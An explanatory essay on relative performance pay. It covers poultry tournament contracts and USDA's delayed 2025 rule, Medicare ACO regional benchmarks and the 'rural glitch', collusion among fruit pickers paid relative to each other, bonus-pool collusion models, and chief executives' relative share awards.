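Baker's condition concerns how the agent can affect the benchmark, but the growers' main complaint is about the company, which chooses the chicks and feed each grower gets. Popular Information argues that these inputs largely determine how efficient a farm looks.

Suppose the company sends the grower whose cost is 40 cents a batch of weak chicks that adds 2 cents to it. His cost rises to 42 cents, the group average rises to 40.2 cents, and his fee falls to 4.2 cents. He loses $4,500, the same amount as when he was in a strong group, and the other nine growers gain $500 each.

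The company's total bill is still $150,000, so it can't save on fees by handing out bad chicks. But it can therefore punish a grower at almost no cost. Some chicks are always weaker than others, and some grower has to take them. If the company sends them to a grower who has complained, the money he loses goes to his neighbours, and he can't easily prove that it was deliberate. Growers seem to worry about this. One comment to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) argued that the department would find it nearly impossible to learn about contracts by contacting growers directly, because they fear retaliation.

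If chicks vary in quality, some growers will get weaker ones even when the company allocates them at random. Comparing growers with the group average doesn't remove this luck, because it differs from grower to grower. The company often has a good idea of which batches were weak, and by Holmström's principle it should use that information in setting the fee. It could adjust the fee for the source of the chicks, or compare only growers who received similar ones.

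The companies reply that growers are much better off than they would be alone. Chicken Check In's *The Tournament System*, an industry page, notes that growers don't have to produce chicks, develop feed or find buyers. It claims that the companies remove about 97 per cent of the economic risk an independent grower would bear, and cites a 1995 paper by Knoeber and Thurman. The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a farm advocacy group, claims instead that the system transfers as much of the financial risk as possible to growers.

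These claims use different baselines. An independent farmer buys his own feed and sells his own birds, so he is exposed to the market price of both. A contract grower is not exposed to either price, and wouldn't be even if he were paid a flat fee per pound. The 97 per cent figure therefore measures the benefit of the whole contract and doesn't show how much of it comes from comparing growers. It also isn't evidence against a grower's suspicion that his company gives him bad chicks on purpose.

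The better defence of the comparison itself is that companies can't observe effort and need some way to reward it. In Grist's *Does the chicken industry pluck farmers*, three agricultural economists all praised the system as the most efficient way to deliver cheap, consistent chicken. Their judgement about efficiency is compatible with the growers' complaint. A company could keep nearly all of the benefit while accepting limits on how it allocates inputs.

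### The rule of January 2025

USDA tried to impose some limits of this kind. It proposed a rule in June 2024, citing numerous complaints from growers, and published the final version on 16 January 2025. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, summarises the rule's four provisions. A company may not reduce a grower's pay because of his ranking. USDA will presume a violation if a company's total ranking-based payments for the year exceed a threshold. The company must compare growers fairly and document how it does so. It must also disclose certain information when it asks a grower to invest in his farm.

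The duty of fair comparison addresses the growers' complaint most directly, because it applies to how the company designs and runs the system. The ban on deductions changes the formula, so in the example the four growers with above-average costs would get the base rate of 6 cents instead of 5, 5, 4 and 3. If nothing else changed, the company would pay an extra $17,500, nearly 12 per cent more. It could recover that by lowering the base rate to 5.3 cents.

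Whichever it did, the grower at 43 cents would no longer gain anything from saving a cent, because his cost would still be above the average. He might work harder anyway to keep his contract. But the ban would give the weakest growers more insurance and weaken their incentives, and nobody knows by how much it would weaken them. When a commenter cited economic research on this, USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service replied that the research didn't cover what growers would do without deductions and with a limit on the variability of performance payments.

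The National Chicken Council, the companies' trade association, claims in NCC Washington Report's *USDA Officially Delays Poultry Payment Rule* (2026) that the rule would have "effectively banned performance-based bonuses" and required the same rate for every grower. This doesn't match the provisions, which forbid deductions and discourage large bonuses but allow smaller ones. Supporters of the rule noted that a consent decree in a federal case against Cargill already requires the company to limit performance pay and stop cutting base pay. The agency replied that the decree includes nothing equivalent to the duty of fair comparison, and that the agency wanted to study the effects across the whole industry.

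The rule was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but in March USDA proposed a delay, citing the rule's cost, legal and policy questions, and encouragement from Congress. It had estimated significant costs for companies and growers but had not quantified the benefits. Growers' supporters objected that steadier pay and less deception were real benefits even without a figure attached. Of more than 2,800 comments, about 2,700 opposed the delay and about a dozen supported it, although roughly 2,600 were form letters. USDA made the delay final without changes on 1 June, and the rule is now due to take effect on 31 December 2027.

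The department also intends to withdraw the rule. The government's regulatory agenda of July 2026 listed it for rescission, along with two other rules on livestock and poultry contracts, according to NCC Washington Report's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026). The chicken council welcomed the plan and called the rules "rushed, one-size-fits-all mandates". The American Farm Bureau Federation and the National Farmers Union, two of the largest farm organisations, said in a joint statement that they were troubled by it, as Wicks reported in *Three Biden-era competition rules marked for rescission under Trump Administration's regulatory agenda* (2026). Common Dreams' *'A Slap in the Face'* reported that USDA had scheduled the first formal proposals for July and October. The listing has no legal force, and USDA must propose a rescission and take comments before making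 it final. As of October 2026, the rule has not taken effect, and companies can still deduct from the pay of growers who do worse than the average.

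## Medicare care organisations counted in their own regional average

A chicken grower in a group of ten makes up a tenth of his own comparison average, while some accountable care organisations (ACOs) in the United States make up nearly a third of theirs. An ACO is a group of doctors, often with hospitals, that together take responsibility for what their patients cost Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people. Medicare still pays them for each service. After each year, it compares the ACO's spending per patient with a target. If the ACO spent little enough and met a quality standard, it keeps part of the difference. Some ACOs also have to repay part of any overspending.

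The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs this arrangement, which is called the Medicare Shared Savings Program. It covers 511 accountable care organisations (ACOs) and 12.6 million patients, according to Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026). For 2024, CMS paid ACOs $4.1 billion in shared savings and counted about $2.5 billion more as Medicare's own gain. Minemyer (2026), in *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved $2.5B last year*, reported that the 2025 figure was the highest in the programme's history. But CMS measures these savings against the targets, so the savings figures are reliable only if the targets are.

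An ACO's target starts from what its own patients cost in the years before its agreement with Medicare. CMS then changes the target in two ways, using spending in the counties where those patients live. The regional adjustment moves the target part of the way towards the regional average, so an ACO that is cheaper than its region gets a higher target. The yearly update raises the target as costs grow. If a bad flu season makes everybody's patients more expensive, the update allows for it, just as the ice-cream owner's comparison allowed for the weather.

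### The rural glitch

The regional average includes the ACO's own patients. *Regional Benchmarking or Regional Bonus?*, a commentary on the website of the managed-care journal AJMC, gives an example of the effect. It presents the view of Aledade, a company that ran 15 ACOs in 2017 and stood to gain from a change, but most of the arithmetic is easy to check.

Suppose an ACO treats 30 per cent of the patients in its region at a cost of $9,000 each, while everyone else's patients cost $10,000. (Both figures allow for how sick the patients are.) The ACO's true advantage is $1,000. But the regional average is

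0.3 × $9,000 + 0.7 × $10,000 = $9,700

and CMS therefore counts an advantage of only $700. This is the self-inclusion problem again, with a share of 0.3.

Suppose the ACO cuts its costs by 5 per cent and nothing else changes. According to the commentary, this lowers the regional trend by 1.5 per cent, which is 30 per cent of 5 per cent. That would be exact if the ACO's patients cost the same as everyone else's. With the costs in the example, the ACO saves $450 a patient and the regional average falls by $135, or about 1.4 per cent. If regional growth alone sets the update, the ACO's target falls by about $125, and CMS measures a saving of $325 instead of $450. An ACO that keeps half of its measured savings gets about $162 a patient instead of $225.

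The commentary combines the two effects and says that the ACO loses "2.7% of its savings against total cost of care". The figure only makes sense as a percentage of the total cost, not of the savings, which makes the loss about $240 a patient. It also assumes that the regional adjustment moves the target 35 per cent of the way towards the regional average, a weight that the commentary doesn't state. At that weight, the missing $300 of advantage would cost the ACO $105, or about 1.2 per cent of its costs, and the other effect would add 1.5 per cent. At a weight of 50 per cent, the total would be about 3.2 per cent.

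It is more useful to keep the two losses separate because they affect different decisions. The $105 loss mainly affects whether the ACO wants to be in the programme, since it occurs even if the ACO saves nothing this year. The $125 loss weakens the ACO's reason to save, since it occurs only if the ACO saves.

The same calculation can work in an ACO's favour. If an ACO's costs rise, they push up regional growth, which raises its own target, as a later AJMC article points out. An ACO that costs more than its neighbours also gains from being in the average. If its patients cost $11,000 and everyone else's cost $10,000, the regional average is $10,300, and CMS counts a disadvantage of $700 instead of $1,000.

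ACOs with large shares of their region's patients lose the most. These tend to be rural, because a small organisation can treat much of a thinly populated county, so critics call the problem the "rural glitch". Aledade's ACOs had shares between 3.8 and 32.2 per cent, and the loss is trivial at the lower end. An ACO with half the region's patients has to save 6 per cent for CMS to measure 3 per cent, and it may get nothing if its measured savings fall below the programme's minimum. The later AJMC article, which also argues for a change, estimates that an ACO with a 20 per cent share earns more than $4 million less over five years than an otherwise identical one with 5 per cent.

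Medicare could in principle correct the incentive by letting ACOs with large shares of their region keep more of their measured savings, but some ACOs already keep 75 per cent. To give an ACO with 30 per cent of its region the same incentive as a tiny ACO that keeps 75 per cent, Medicare would have to pay it 107 per cent of its measured savings.

### Why Medicare kept the patients in

Leaving each ACO's patients out of its regional average would be simpler. Many commenters on the original rule asked for this, and one noted that commercial contracts don't usually include an ACO in its own comparison group. CMS (2016) gave several reasons for refusing when it adopted the rule, although AJMC's commentary says the only specific one was that some rural areas would have too few patients left.

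If an ACO treats 90 per cent of a county's patients, the comparison group may be so small that a few serious illnesses could change the ACO's target a lot. CMS considered adding neighbouring counties in such cases but thought this would be cumbersome and hard to do consistently. The commentary replies that Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to ordinary Medicare, has enlarged its regions in this way for years.

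CMS also worried about bias, because an ACO might specialise in poor or very sick patients and the region's other patients might then be a bad comparison. Keeping the ACO in the average reduces this error. If the other patients cost $500 less for reasons unrelated to good care, an ACO with a 30 per cent share is only $350 worse off in the comparison. But real differences shrink by the same 30 per cent, so keeping the ACO in the average doesn't make good care any easier to distinguish from luck.

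The remaining reasons were administrative. CMS would have needed separate county figures for every ACO in every year, which it thought would be hard for outsiders to follow and would delay its reports. But it can get the figure it needs from numbers it already has. In the example, the average for everyone else's patients is

($9,700 − 0.3 × $9,000) / 0.7 = $10,000

According to the later AJMC article, CMS itself outlined a calculation of this kind in its proposed payment rule for 2022. The administrative objection therefore looks weak, although the calculation doesn't help in regions with few other patients.

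One supporter of the design told CMS that it would let Medicare keep more of the savings as ACOs succeeded. It probably would, but that is a reason to pay ACOs less, and Medicare could do that openly by lowering the share of savings ACOs keep, without treating rural ACOs worse than urban ones.

A leave-one-out average would give ACOs a better incentive to save money but also a slightly stronger one to avoid expensive patients, which is another argument for keeping an ACO's own patients in the regional average. Suppose an ACO treats 6,000 of a region's 20,000 patients, everyone costs $10,000 on average, and the ACO moves a $100,000 patient to another practice. Its own average falls by about $15. The regional average doesn't change, because the patient still lives there. If CMS left the ACO's patients out, however, this patient would now count among the others and raise their average by about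 $6. Adjusting for how sick patients are reduces both figures.

### A growth rate fixed in advance

CMS first tried to reduce the problem in 2019 by blending regional growth with national growth, which a single ACO barely affects. Because the blend gives regional growth less weight, an ACO's savings lower its target by less. The blend also makes the comparison noisier, because national growth doesn't reflect a local flu outbreak or a price rise at the local hospital. NAACOS, an association of ACOs, goes too far in arguing that the change only introduced random variation, helping an ACO when national costs happen to grow faster than regional ones and hurting it when they don't. NAACOS wanted CMS to remove each ACO's patients from the regional average instead. The Rural ACO Improvement Act, a Senate bill that AAMC describes, also aimed to fix the problem.

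A further repair came with CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2023 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2022). For agreements starting in 2024 or later, one third of the yearly update comes from a forecast of national spending called the Accountable Care Prospective Trend. The government's actuaries make the forecast near the start of an ACO's five-year agreement and don't revise it for what happens later. The other two thirds still come from the blend of regional and national growth. If the blended rate is 5 per cent and the forecast is 6 per cent, the target rises by

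(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 6%) = 5.33%

If the ACO's savings pull the blended rate down to 4 per cent, the target still rises by 4.67 per cent, so the ACO loses two thirds of a percentage point instead of a whole one.

The table shows how much an ACO's target falls for each dollar the ACO saves. It assumes that the ACO's patients cost about the same as everyone else's, and that the weight on national growth in the blend equals the ACO's share of its region.

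| ACO's share of the region | Regional growth only | Regional and national blend | Blend plus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5¢ | 5¢ | 3¢ |
| 20% | 20¢ | 16¢ | 11¢ |
| 30% | 30¢ | 21¢ | 14¢ |
| 50% | 50¢ | 25¢ | 17¢ |

On these assumptions, the two fixes remove about half of the loss for an ACO with a 30 per cent share and two thirds for one with a 50 per cent share. The remaining loss still weakens the incentive to save, and the forecast does not correct the regional adjustment, which still counts a $1,000 advantage as $700.

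CMS makes the forecast in advance, so no ACO's savings can lower it. This helps with a problem that removing each ACO's own patients from the regional average would not solve. If three ACOs treat most of a region's patients and all of them cut costs, each one's savings lower the other two's targets. The lower targets don't weaken any single ACO's incentive to save, because it can't control what the other two do, but they make the programme less rewarding for all three.

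According to eCFR's *Accountable Care Prospective Trend (ACPT)*, CMS turns the forecast into a dollar amount based on national spending, adjusts it for how sick the ACO's patients are, and divides it by the ACO's own past spending, so the percentage increase varies between ACOs. A forecast increase of $600 would be 6 per cent for an ACO whose patients had cost $10,000 and 5 per cent for one whose equally sick patients had cost $12,000.

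A forecast can't allow for luck that nobody predicted. Suppose the actuaries forecast growth of 5 per cent, but an expensive new drug raises costs by 8 per cent everywhere. A small ACO that holds its own growth to 6 per cent has done well. If the forecast alone set its target, the ACO would appear to have overspent by about 1 per cent. If the forecast counts for one third, the target rises by 7 per cent, and the ACO gets credit for about half of what it saved.

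CMS partly allowed for this in 2022 by protecting ACOs from owing more than they would have under the older blend, but the protection didn't apply to payments for savings. In July 2026, CMS (2026) proposed keeping the forecast between 1 percentage point below and 1.5 points above actual national growth, and it adopted these limits in November. With these limits, the forecast part in the example would rise from 5 to 7 per cent and the target would rise by 7.67 per cent, so the ACO would get credit for most of its saving.

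The limits apply to agreements that start in 2027 or later. CMS also applied the lower limit to agreements that started between 2024 and 2026, and delayed the 2025 settlement to do so, presumably because growth had exceeded the forecast or CMS thought it might. The limits bring back some of the comparison with other providers that the forecast had replaced, but the comparison is national, so even an ACO that dominates its region has almost no influence on it.

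### Past savings and later targets

An ACO's past savings can also lower its target, an effect economists call a ratchet. When an ACO renews its agreement, CMS bases the new target on the ACO's recent spending. If the ACO has cut its costs from $10,000 to $9,500, the new target starts at $9,500, and the ACO has to find further savings to earn anything.

Unlike the rural glitch, the ratchet doesn't depend on the ACO's share of its region. An ACO with 1 per cent of the patients faces it in full, and removing its patients from the regional average wouldn't help. The ratchet also works more slowly, because CMS doesn't recalculate the starting point until the next agreement. An ACO near the end of an agreement might put off an expensive reform, since it would have little time to profit before the savings lowered its target.

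Since 2024, CMS has added part of an ACO's earlier savings back to its new target. The share was 50 per cent and rises to 75 per cent for agreements that start in 2027, so an ACO that saved $500 a patient gets $375 added instead of $250. But an ACO that spends less than its region gets the higher of this amount and its regional adjustment. If its regional adjustment is $350, the new rule increases the amount added by only $25, from $350 to $375.

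CMS has also asked for views on setting targets independently of observed spending. This could end both the ratchet and the rural glitch, but ACOs would then depend heavily on CMS's forecasts.

### Who joins and which patients count

ACOs join voluntarily, so the regional adjustment also affects which ones take part. The ACO that CMS credits with a $700 advantage earns about $262 a patient before it saves anything new, if the adjustment is weighted at 50 per cent and it keeps 75 per cent of its measured savings. An ACO that costs more than its region has to make up the gap before it earns anything.

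Some evidence suggests that expensive ACOs responded by leaving the programme or not joining it. Bailey's *Benchmark Regionalization in MSSP Disincentivized Higher-Spending ACOs* reports a *Health Affairs* study that found more higher-spending ACOs left after CMS included regional spending in the targets. ACOs that joined after the change had baseline spending deviations 3.5 times lower than those that joined before it. CMS agreed in 2022 that the programme increasingly underrepresented higher-spending patients. Other changes may have contributed, since CMS was also pushing ACOs to accept responsibility for losses, which interested parties described as a barrier to joining. But the pattern is what one would expect from the payment formula, and it matters because the most expensive providers could probably save the most.

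CMS responded by tightening the limit on how far the regional adjustment can lower a target. The limit fell from 5 per cent of national spending per patient to 1.5 per cent. If national spending were $12,000 per patient, the largest possible reduction would fall from $600 to $180. CMS shrinks the reduction further for ACOs with many poor or very sick patients.

ACOs may also be able to influence which patients count as theirs. Medicare uses bills to assign each patient to the group that provided most of their primary care. A doctor who belongs to an ACO but also works elsewhere could bill an expensive patient's visits through the other practice, so that the patient no longer counts towards the ACO's costs. National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* calls this "lemon dropping" and the reverse, pulling in healthy patients, "cherry picking".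 From 2028, if a doctor bills for the same patient both inside and outside the ACO, CMS will ignore the outside bills when it assigns the patient.

CMS simulated the change with 2025 data. Legal 500 reports that 64 per cent of ACOs would gain less than 1 per cent more patients, but 3 per cent would gain 6 to 43 per cent more. Outside billing therefore seems to matter a great deal to a few ACOs. The simulation doesn't measure how many doctors billed outside their ACO to avoid expensive patients, and many have ordinary reasons to work in two places.

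An ACO can also make its patients look sicker by recording more diagnoses, which would raise its target. CMS therefore caps the credit it gives for rising sickness at 3 per cent over five years. In 2021, according to AJMC, CMS applied this cap to the ACO but not to its region. If costs and recorded sickness both grew by 6 per cent everywhere, the ACO's adjusted costs appeared to rise by 3 per cent while the region's didn't rise.

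### What the 2027 payment rule changed

CMS proposed its payment rule for 2027 on 14 July 2026 and issued the final version in November, keeping the main proposed changes to ACO targets. Besides limiting the forecast and giving more credit for past savings, the rule changed the terms of the programme's two tracks. ACOs at Level E, the top level of the BASIC track, will keep 60 per cent of their measured savings instead of 50. ACOs in the riskier ENHANCED track will still keep 75 per cent, but for those that are cheaper than their region, the regional adjustment will count for at most 35 per cent instead of 50. CMS emphasised in the final rule that this change begins only with an ACO's second agreement.

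CMS explained that ENHANCED ACOs had much larger favourable regional adjustments on average, while Level E ACOs saved more for Medicare's trust funds. It suspected that some ACOs chose the ENHANCED track for the adjustment rather than because they could cut costs. The rule also raises the targets of ACOs that recruit doctors and patients new to this kind of care, and loosens the cap on upward adjustments for ACOs with sicker patients. CMS projects that the whole package will save Medicare $5.5 billion between 2027 and 2036, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion.

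Neither CMS's summary of the proposal nor the two legal summaries of the final rule mention removing an ACO's own patients from its regional average. The lower weight reduces what the glitch costs some ENHANCED ACOs. In the example, the missing $300 of advantage lowers the target by $105 instead of $150. But the ACO's whole regional adjustment also falls, from $350 to $245, which leaves it worse off.

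## Fruit pickers who held back together

Chicken growers paid relative to the group average would also gain by holding back together, but they work on separate farms and can't easily check on one another. Fruit pickers often work within sight of each other. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul found in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005) that pickers on a British farm worked much faster once the farm stopped basing their pay on how they compared with each other.

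The study uses the farm's personnel records for the 2002 season. The pickers were seasonal workers, mostly from eastern Europe, who lived on the farm. For the first half of the season, the farm worked out the rate per kilogram only after the day's picking:

rate per kilogram = w / ȳ

Here w is a target hourly wage, which the farm fixed at the start of the season, and ȳ is the average kilograms picked per hour by the workers in that field that day. Someone who picked yᵢ kilograms an hour earned w × yᵢ/ȳ an hour. Because the farm divided by the average instead of subtracting it, pay stayed the same when sparse fruit slowed everyone by the same proportion.

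Midway through the season, the farm switched to an ordinary piece rate, which it set before picking began. Bandiera and colleagues followed 142 pickers who worked under both schemes, across 22 fields and 108 days. Average picking rose from about 5 kilograms an hour to about 8, an increase of 59 per cent. They report an effect of at least 50 per cent.

### Other explanations for the jump

Fields ripen and pickers improve with practice, so output might have risen anyway. But the increase remained when the study compared each picker with himself and allowed for differences between fields, how far each field was through its harvest, the picker's experience and any general trend over the season.

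Each picker's own output counts towards the average, but this effect is far too small to explain why the pickers held back. In a field of forty pickers, one who speeds up by 1 per cent raises the average by 0.025 per cent, so his pay rises by about 0.975 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The farm did not start paying more for each extra kilogram either. Suppose pickers averaged £5 an hour under both schemes. At the old rate of 5 kilograms an hour, that is £1 a kilogram, and at the new rate of 8 it is about 63p. So a picker who cared only about his own pay had more reason to hurry under the old scheme.

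Someone who picked twice as much as his neighbour earned twice as much under either scheme, but only under one of them could his picking lower his neighbour's rate. Unequal pay therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference in how much people picked, though it can also discourage people. Ashraf and Bandiera (2018), in a review of social incentives at work, note that unequal pay within a group might make the least productive workers even less productive.

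### What one fast picker costs the others

Suppose forty people work an eight-hour day and earn an average of £40 each under the old scheme. Each can pick slowly, at 5 kilograms an hour, or fast, at 8. Picking fast takes extra effort that a picker would pay £8 a day to avoid.

Everyone earns £40 whether they all pick slowly or all pick fast, but picking fast is more tiring. If one person picks fast while the rest go slowly, the average rises to 5.075 kilograms and he earns £63.05. The other thirty-nine lose 59p each, which adds up to his extra £23.05. The farm's daily wage bill is £1,600 in all three cases, just as the chicken company's bill for its ten growers was fixed.

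A selfish picker who expected to work there for one day would pick fast, since the extra £23.05 more than covers £8 of effort. He would also pick fast if everyone else did, because picking slowly would then cut his pay to about £25. So the pickers are in the prisoner's dilemma that tends to undermine such agreements.

Bandiera and colleagues estimated that the average picker behaved as though a pound his co-workers lost mattered to him about 65 per cent as much as a pound of his own. In this example, he would count the others' £23.05 loss as about £14.98. That leaves him a gain of £8.07, barely enough to make the effort worthwhile.

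The pickers also told the researchers who their friends on the farm were. Under the old scheme, people picked more slowly when more of the people around them were friends, especially in small groups. Under the piece rate, neither friends nor group size affected how fast they picked.

Bandiera and colleagues rule out pure kindness to friends as the explanation. The farm also grew a second kind of fruit on tall, dense shrubs that blocked the pickers' view of one another, and there the change of pay scheme made no significant difference to how fast they worked. A picker who slowed down purely out of kindness would have done so behind a shrub too, because his speed still affected his friends' pay. The result also makes it less likely that some other improvement on the farm caused the jump, unless that improvement didn't affect the taller plants.

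Fleckinger and colleagues describe the pickers as enforcing collusion, which goes a little beyond this evidence. Visibility would matter if pickers feared retaliation, but also if they disliked disapproving looks or would go slowly only while they could see others doing so. The two fruits may also differ in ways other than height. The comparison supports the narrower claim that holding back depended on pickers being able to watch each other.

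*The Evolution of Cooperative Norms* (2011), which studies the same change of pay scheme, adds that the pickers learned to hold back, and did so more the longer they had worked under relative pay. Working beside experienced colleagues could substitute for a picker's own experience. New arrivals disrupted the cooperation briefly. Under piece rates, none of these factors affected productivity.

### When holding back survives

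Game theory usually explains why a selfish picker would go slowly, even if he could earn an extra £23.05 by picking fast, by pointing out that he has to work with the same people tomorrow. Suppose they will all pick fast from then on if they catch him picking fast. He gains £15.05 today, after subtracting £8 for the extra effort. On every later day he earns the usual £40 but has to work hard for it, so he is £8 worse off than if the agreement had survived.

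Let δ be the chance, on any day, that the group will work together again the next day. The expected number of further days is δ/(1 − δ), so holding back survives if

£8 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ £15.05

This requires δ to be at least 0.65, or about 1.9 further days together on average. The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups.

| Pickers in the group | Gain from breaking ranks today | Loss to each other picker | Further days together needed |
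|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £7.65 | £5.22 | 1.0 |
| 10 | £12.38 | £2.26 | 1.5 |
| 40 | £15.05 | 59p | 1.9 |

Pickers who expect to work together for weeks could easily meet any of these requirements if they always caught a fast picker. If they catch him only with probability q on any day he picks fast, the expected future loss is multiplied by q. With 20 further days ahead, the loss from a breakdown is £160, so a group of forty can keep holding back only if q is at least about 9 per cent. That is easy to achieve in an open field but probably hard behind tall shrubs.

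Pickers in a small group can also detect a fast picker from their own pay. In a group of four, one fast picker raises the average by 15 per cent, and the others may notice that their pay has dropped by £5.22. In a group of forty, he raises it by 1.5 per cent, which they could easily mistake for the effect of a slightly better patch of fruit.

In theory, the agreement should collapse if the pickers know which day is the last. Nobody can punish a picker after that day, so everyone picks fast on it whatever happened before. Picking fast the day before then carries no penalty either, so everyone does it, and so on back to the first day. The farm's season did end, but a picker might not know which day would be his last with a particular group, and that uncertainty is enough for the calculation with δ to apply again.

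### Collusion over a bonus pool

The same problem arises in offices that divide a fixed bonus pool. A pool appeals to employees who don't trust their manager, because if she has promised to pay out the whole amount, she can't save money by pretending that everyone did badly. But one person's larger share must come out of somebody else's.

Baldenius and Glover (2010), in *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents*, analyse a manager with two employees who can see each other's effort. She divides a pool B equally if they work equally hard, and gives it all to the harder worker if they don't. Hard work costs each of them H. If both slack, each gets B/2 for nothing. An employee who breaks ranks gets the whole pool once, a gain of B/2 − H, but afterwards both work hard and he loses H in every period. At a discount rate of r per period, those losses are worth H/r today. Slacking together therefore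 survives if

B/2 − H < H/r

To prevent collusion, the manager needs a pool of at least 2H(1 + r)/r, where H is the monthly cost of hard work to each employee and r is the monthly discount rate. If H is £100, a pool of £200 would be enough without collusion. To prevent collusion, she needs £600 at a discount rate of 50 per cent, and £2,200 at 10 per cent. The discount rate can include the chance that the relationship ends, so it is lower for employees who expect to stay together longer, and the manager needs a larger pool to stop them colluding.

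Paying the pool only when the team succeeds may not solve this. If one person's effort can largely replace the other's, the hardest agreement for the manager to break is to take turns working. One works this month and collects the pool if the team succeeds, and the other does the same next month.

Employees can also collude without seeing each other's effort, by sharing the prize. Fleckinger and colleagues consider two employees, each of whom wins a prize if he succeeds and the other fails. Suppose each succeeds 60 per cent of the time if he works and 20 per cent if he slacks, his effort costs him £10 and their luck is unrelated. A prize of £62.50 is just enough to make one work if the other does. If both work, each wins 24 per cent of the time, which is worth £15, or £5 after the cost of effort. If both slack, each still wins 16 per cent of the time, which is worth £10. They can keep each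 other slacking by agreeing that any winner will hand his prize to the loser, which leaves neither with a reason to try. The employer would have to raise the prize to £125 to make working as attractive to the pair as slacking.

Joint pay lets the employer benefit from the agents' long relationship. Fleckinger and colleagues draw on a 2001 model by Che and Yoo in which each agent earns a bonus only when both succeed. Each agent then wants his colleague to work, and can punish him for slacking by slacking too. With the same figures, the bonus needed is about £42 if the agents care only about the current period, but about £32 if they value each period at 90 per cent of the one before. When agents are patient enough, joint pay can therefore be cheaper than relative pay even if they share some luck, although relative pay can still be cheaper if their luck is strongly shared.

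### Making it harder to hold back

Fleckinger and colleagues recommend keeping agents apart when their pay depends on beating one another, and putting them together when they share a bonus. On the fruit farm, this might mean spreading friends across fields or spacing pickers out. Larger groups should help, mainly because each person's effort is harder to detect from the average. Hiding who else is in the comparison would make retaliation even harder, but this is hardly practical for people who live and pick together.

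Baldenius and Glover suggest job rotation, which shortens the time employees expect to work together without shortening their time with the firm. On the figures above, a group of forty couldn't sustain the agreement if they expected to split up after one more day. But pickers who live together might carry the agreement from one group to the next, and the farm's experience suggests that new arrivals soon learn to go slowly. Rotation would probably work better between workplaces that have little contact.

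In Baldenius and Glover's model, the manager can also give the whole pool to the same employee whenever both slack, so the other has no reason to join in. This helps when the pool depends on the team's success and each person's effort makes the other's more valuable. It gains her nothing if she pays out the pool regardless of results. It would also look unfair, and it doesn't stop the employees from taking turns slacking.

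Tying part of pay to absolute output works more directly, because the whole group then loses money by holding back. Suppose the farm based a quarter of pay on an ordinary rate of 62.5p a kilogram and the rest on the old formula. If all forty picked slowly, each would earn £36.25 instead of £40. The agreement to pick slowly would then hold only if the pickers expected at least about 3.1 further days together, instead of 1.9. If the ordinary rate made up more than about 53 per cent of pay, the pickers would be better off if they all worked fast, however long they expected to stay together.

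Paying a quarter of wages at the ordinary piece rate exposes pickers to some of the risk from bad fields again. If everyone picks half as much one day, pay falls by an eighth. The farm could reduce this risk by setting a higher rate for poor fields in advance, but it would have to judge the fields by the fruit on them. If it set tomorrow's rate from today's picking, it would create the same kind of ratchet that Medicare's care organisations face.

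### How far one farm generalises

The pickers could hold back together unusually easily because they worked side by side, met again in the evening and could learn within a day how the average had affected their pay. Chicken growers have much less opportunity to do this, and chief executives compared with a share index of rival firms would have to organise something closer to a price-fixing cartel. The 50 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much relative pay lowers productivity elsewhere.

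Friendship can also affect work when nobody's pay depends on anyone else's. In *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) found that workers paid this way worked faster beside friends more able than themselves and slower beside less able friends. This qualifies the earlier finding that friends made no difference under piece rates. Perhaps the two effects had partly cancelled out. A manager who sees friends slowing down together therefore can't assume that they are colluding over pay.

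Evidence from an airline gives some support to the idea that mutual observation matters. Fleckinger and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Knez and Simester of Continental Airlines, where performance improved after the company introduced a collective bonus. Knez and Simester attributed the improvement to employees in the same work group watching one another more closely. Slacking at Continental put everyone's bonus at risk, whereas working hard on the fruit farm cost the other pickers money.

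## Chief executives paid for beating named rivals

A chief executive can harm his rivals much more than a fruit picker can harm his neighbours. If his pay depends on beating other companies, he can cut prices, hire away their engineers or give investors bad news about their market. Gibbons and Murphy thought sabotage of this kind unlikely, because the heads of rival companies have little to do with one another. Several accounting researchers have since found evidence of it, most of it indirect.

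Under the usual award, a company promises an executive some of its shares after three years. The number of shares depends on the company's total shareholder return (the rise in its share price plus dividends) and on how that return ranks among a group of listed peers. The table shows the typical scale reported in *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition* (Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues, 2025), with dollar values for the median target award of $2.6 million.

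| Company's rank among its peers | Share of target award | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 0% | $0 |
| 25th percentile | 25% | $0.65 million |
| 50th percentile | 100% | $2.6 million |
| 75th percentile or higher | 200% | $5.2 million |

This is a tournament. If the payout rises steadily between these points and there are 20 peers, each one the company passes between the 50th and 75th percentiles moves it up 5 percentile points and earns the chief executive another $520,000.

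Some awards are much larger. *Disclosure Costs of Relative Performance Evaluation*, by Martin and Timmermans, describes one at UPS that could pay the chief executive about $17.3 million, or nothing if the company finished in the bottom quarter. JPMorgan Chase ranked itself on a measure of profit instead of shareholder return. Its chief executive would get 365,546 shares if the bank beat every peer, and none if every peer beat the bank. Those shares were worth about $36.75 million when the bank granted them.

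Because these awards pay in shares, they remove only part of the effect of market luck on executives' pay. If all share prices fall by 30 per cent, the company's rank doesn't change and the executive gets the same number of shares, but each is worth 30 per cent less.

Equilar's *Executive Incentive Plans* finds relative shareholder return in 70.4 per cent of chief executives' long-term plans at 500 large American companies. Meridian's *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* (2025) puts the figure at 80 per cent for a group of 200, and Center On Executive Compensation's *Beyond Stock Price* puts it at 58 per cent of performance share programmes in the S&P 500. The three figures cover different companies and measure different things, but each is a majority. The use of relative pay for chief executives has nearly tripled in two decades, according to ECGI's *Costly Sabotage*, in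 which the poaching researchers summarise their work.

### Competing harder than shareholders would like

Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) argued in *Executive compensation, strategic competition, and relative performance evaluation* that competition between companies could explain why such awards were rarer at the time. A manager who gains when a rival does badly will compete more aggressively than his own shareholders want.

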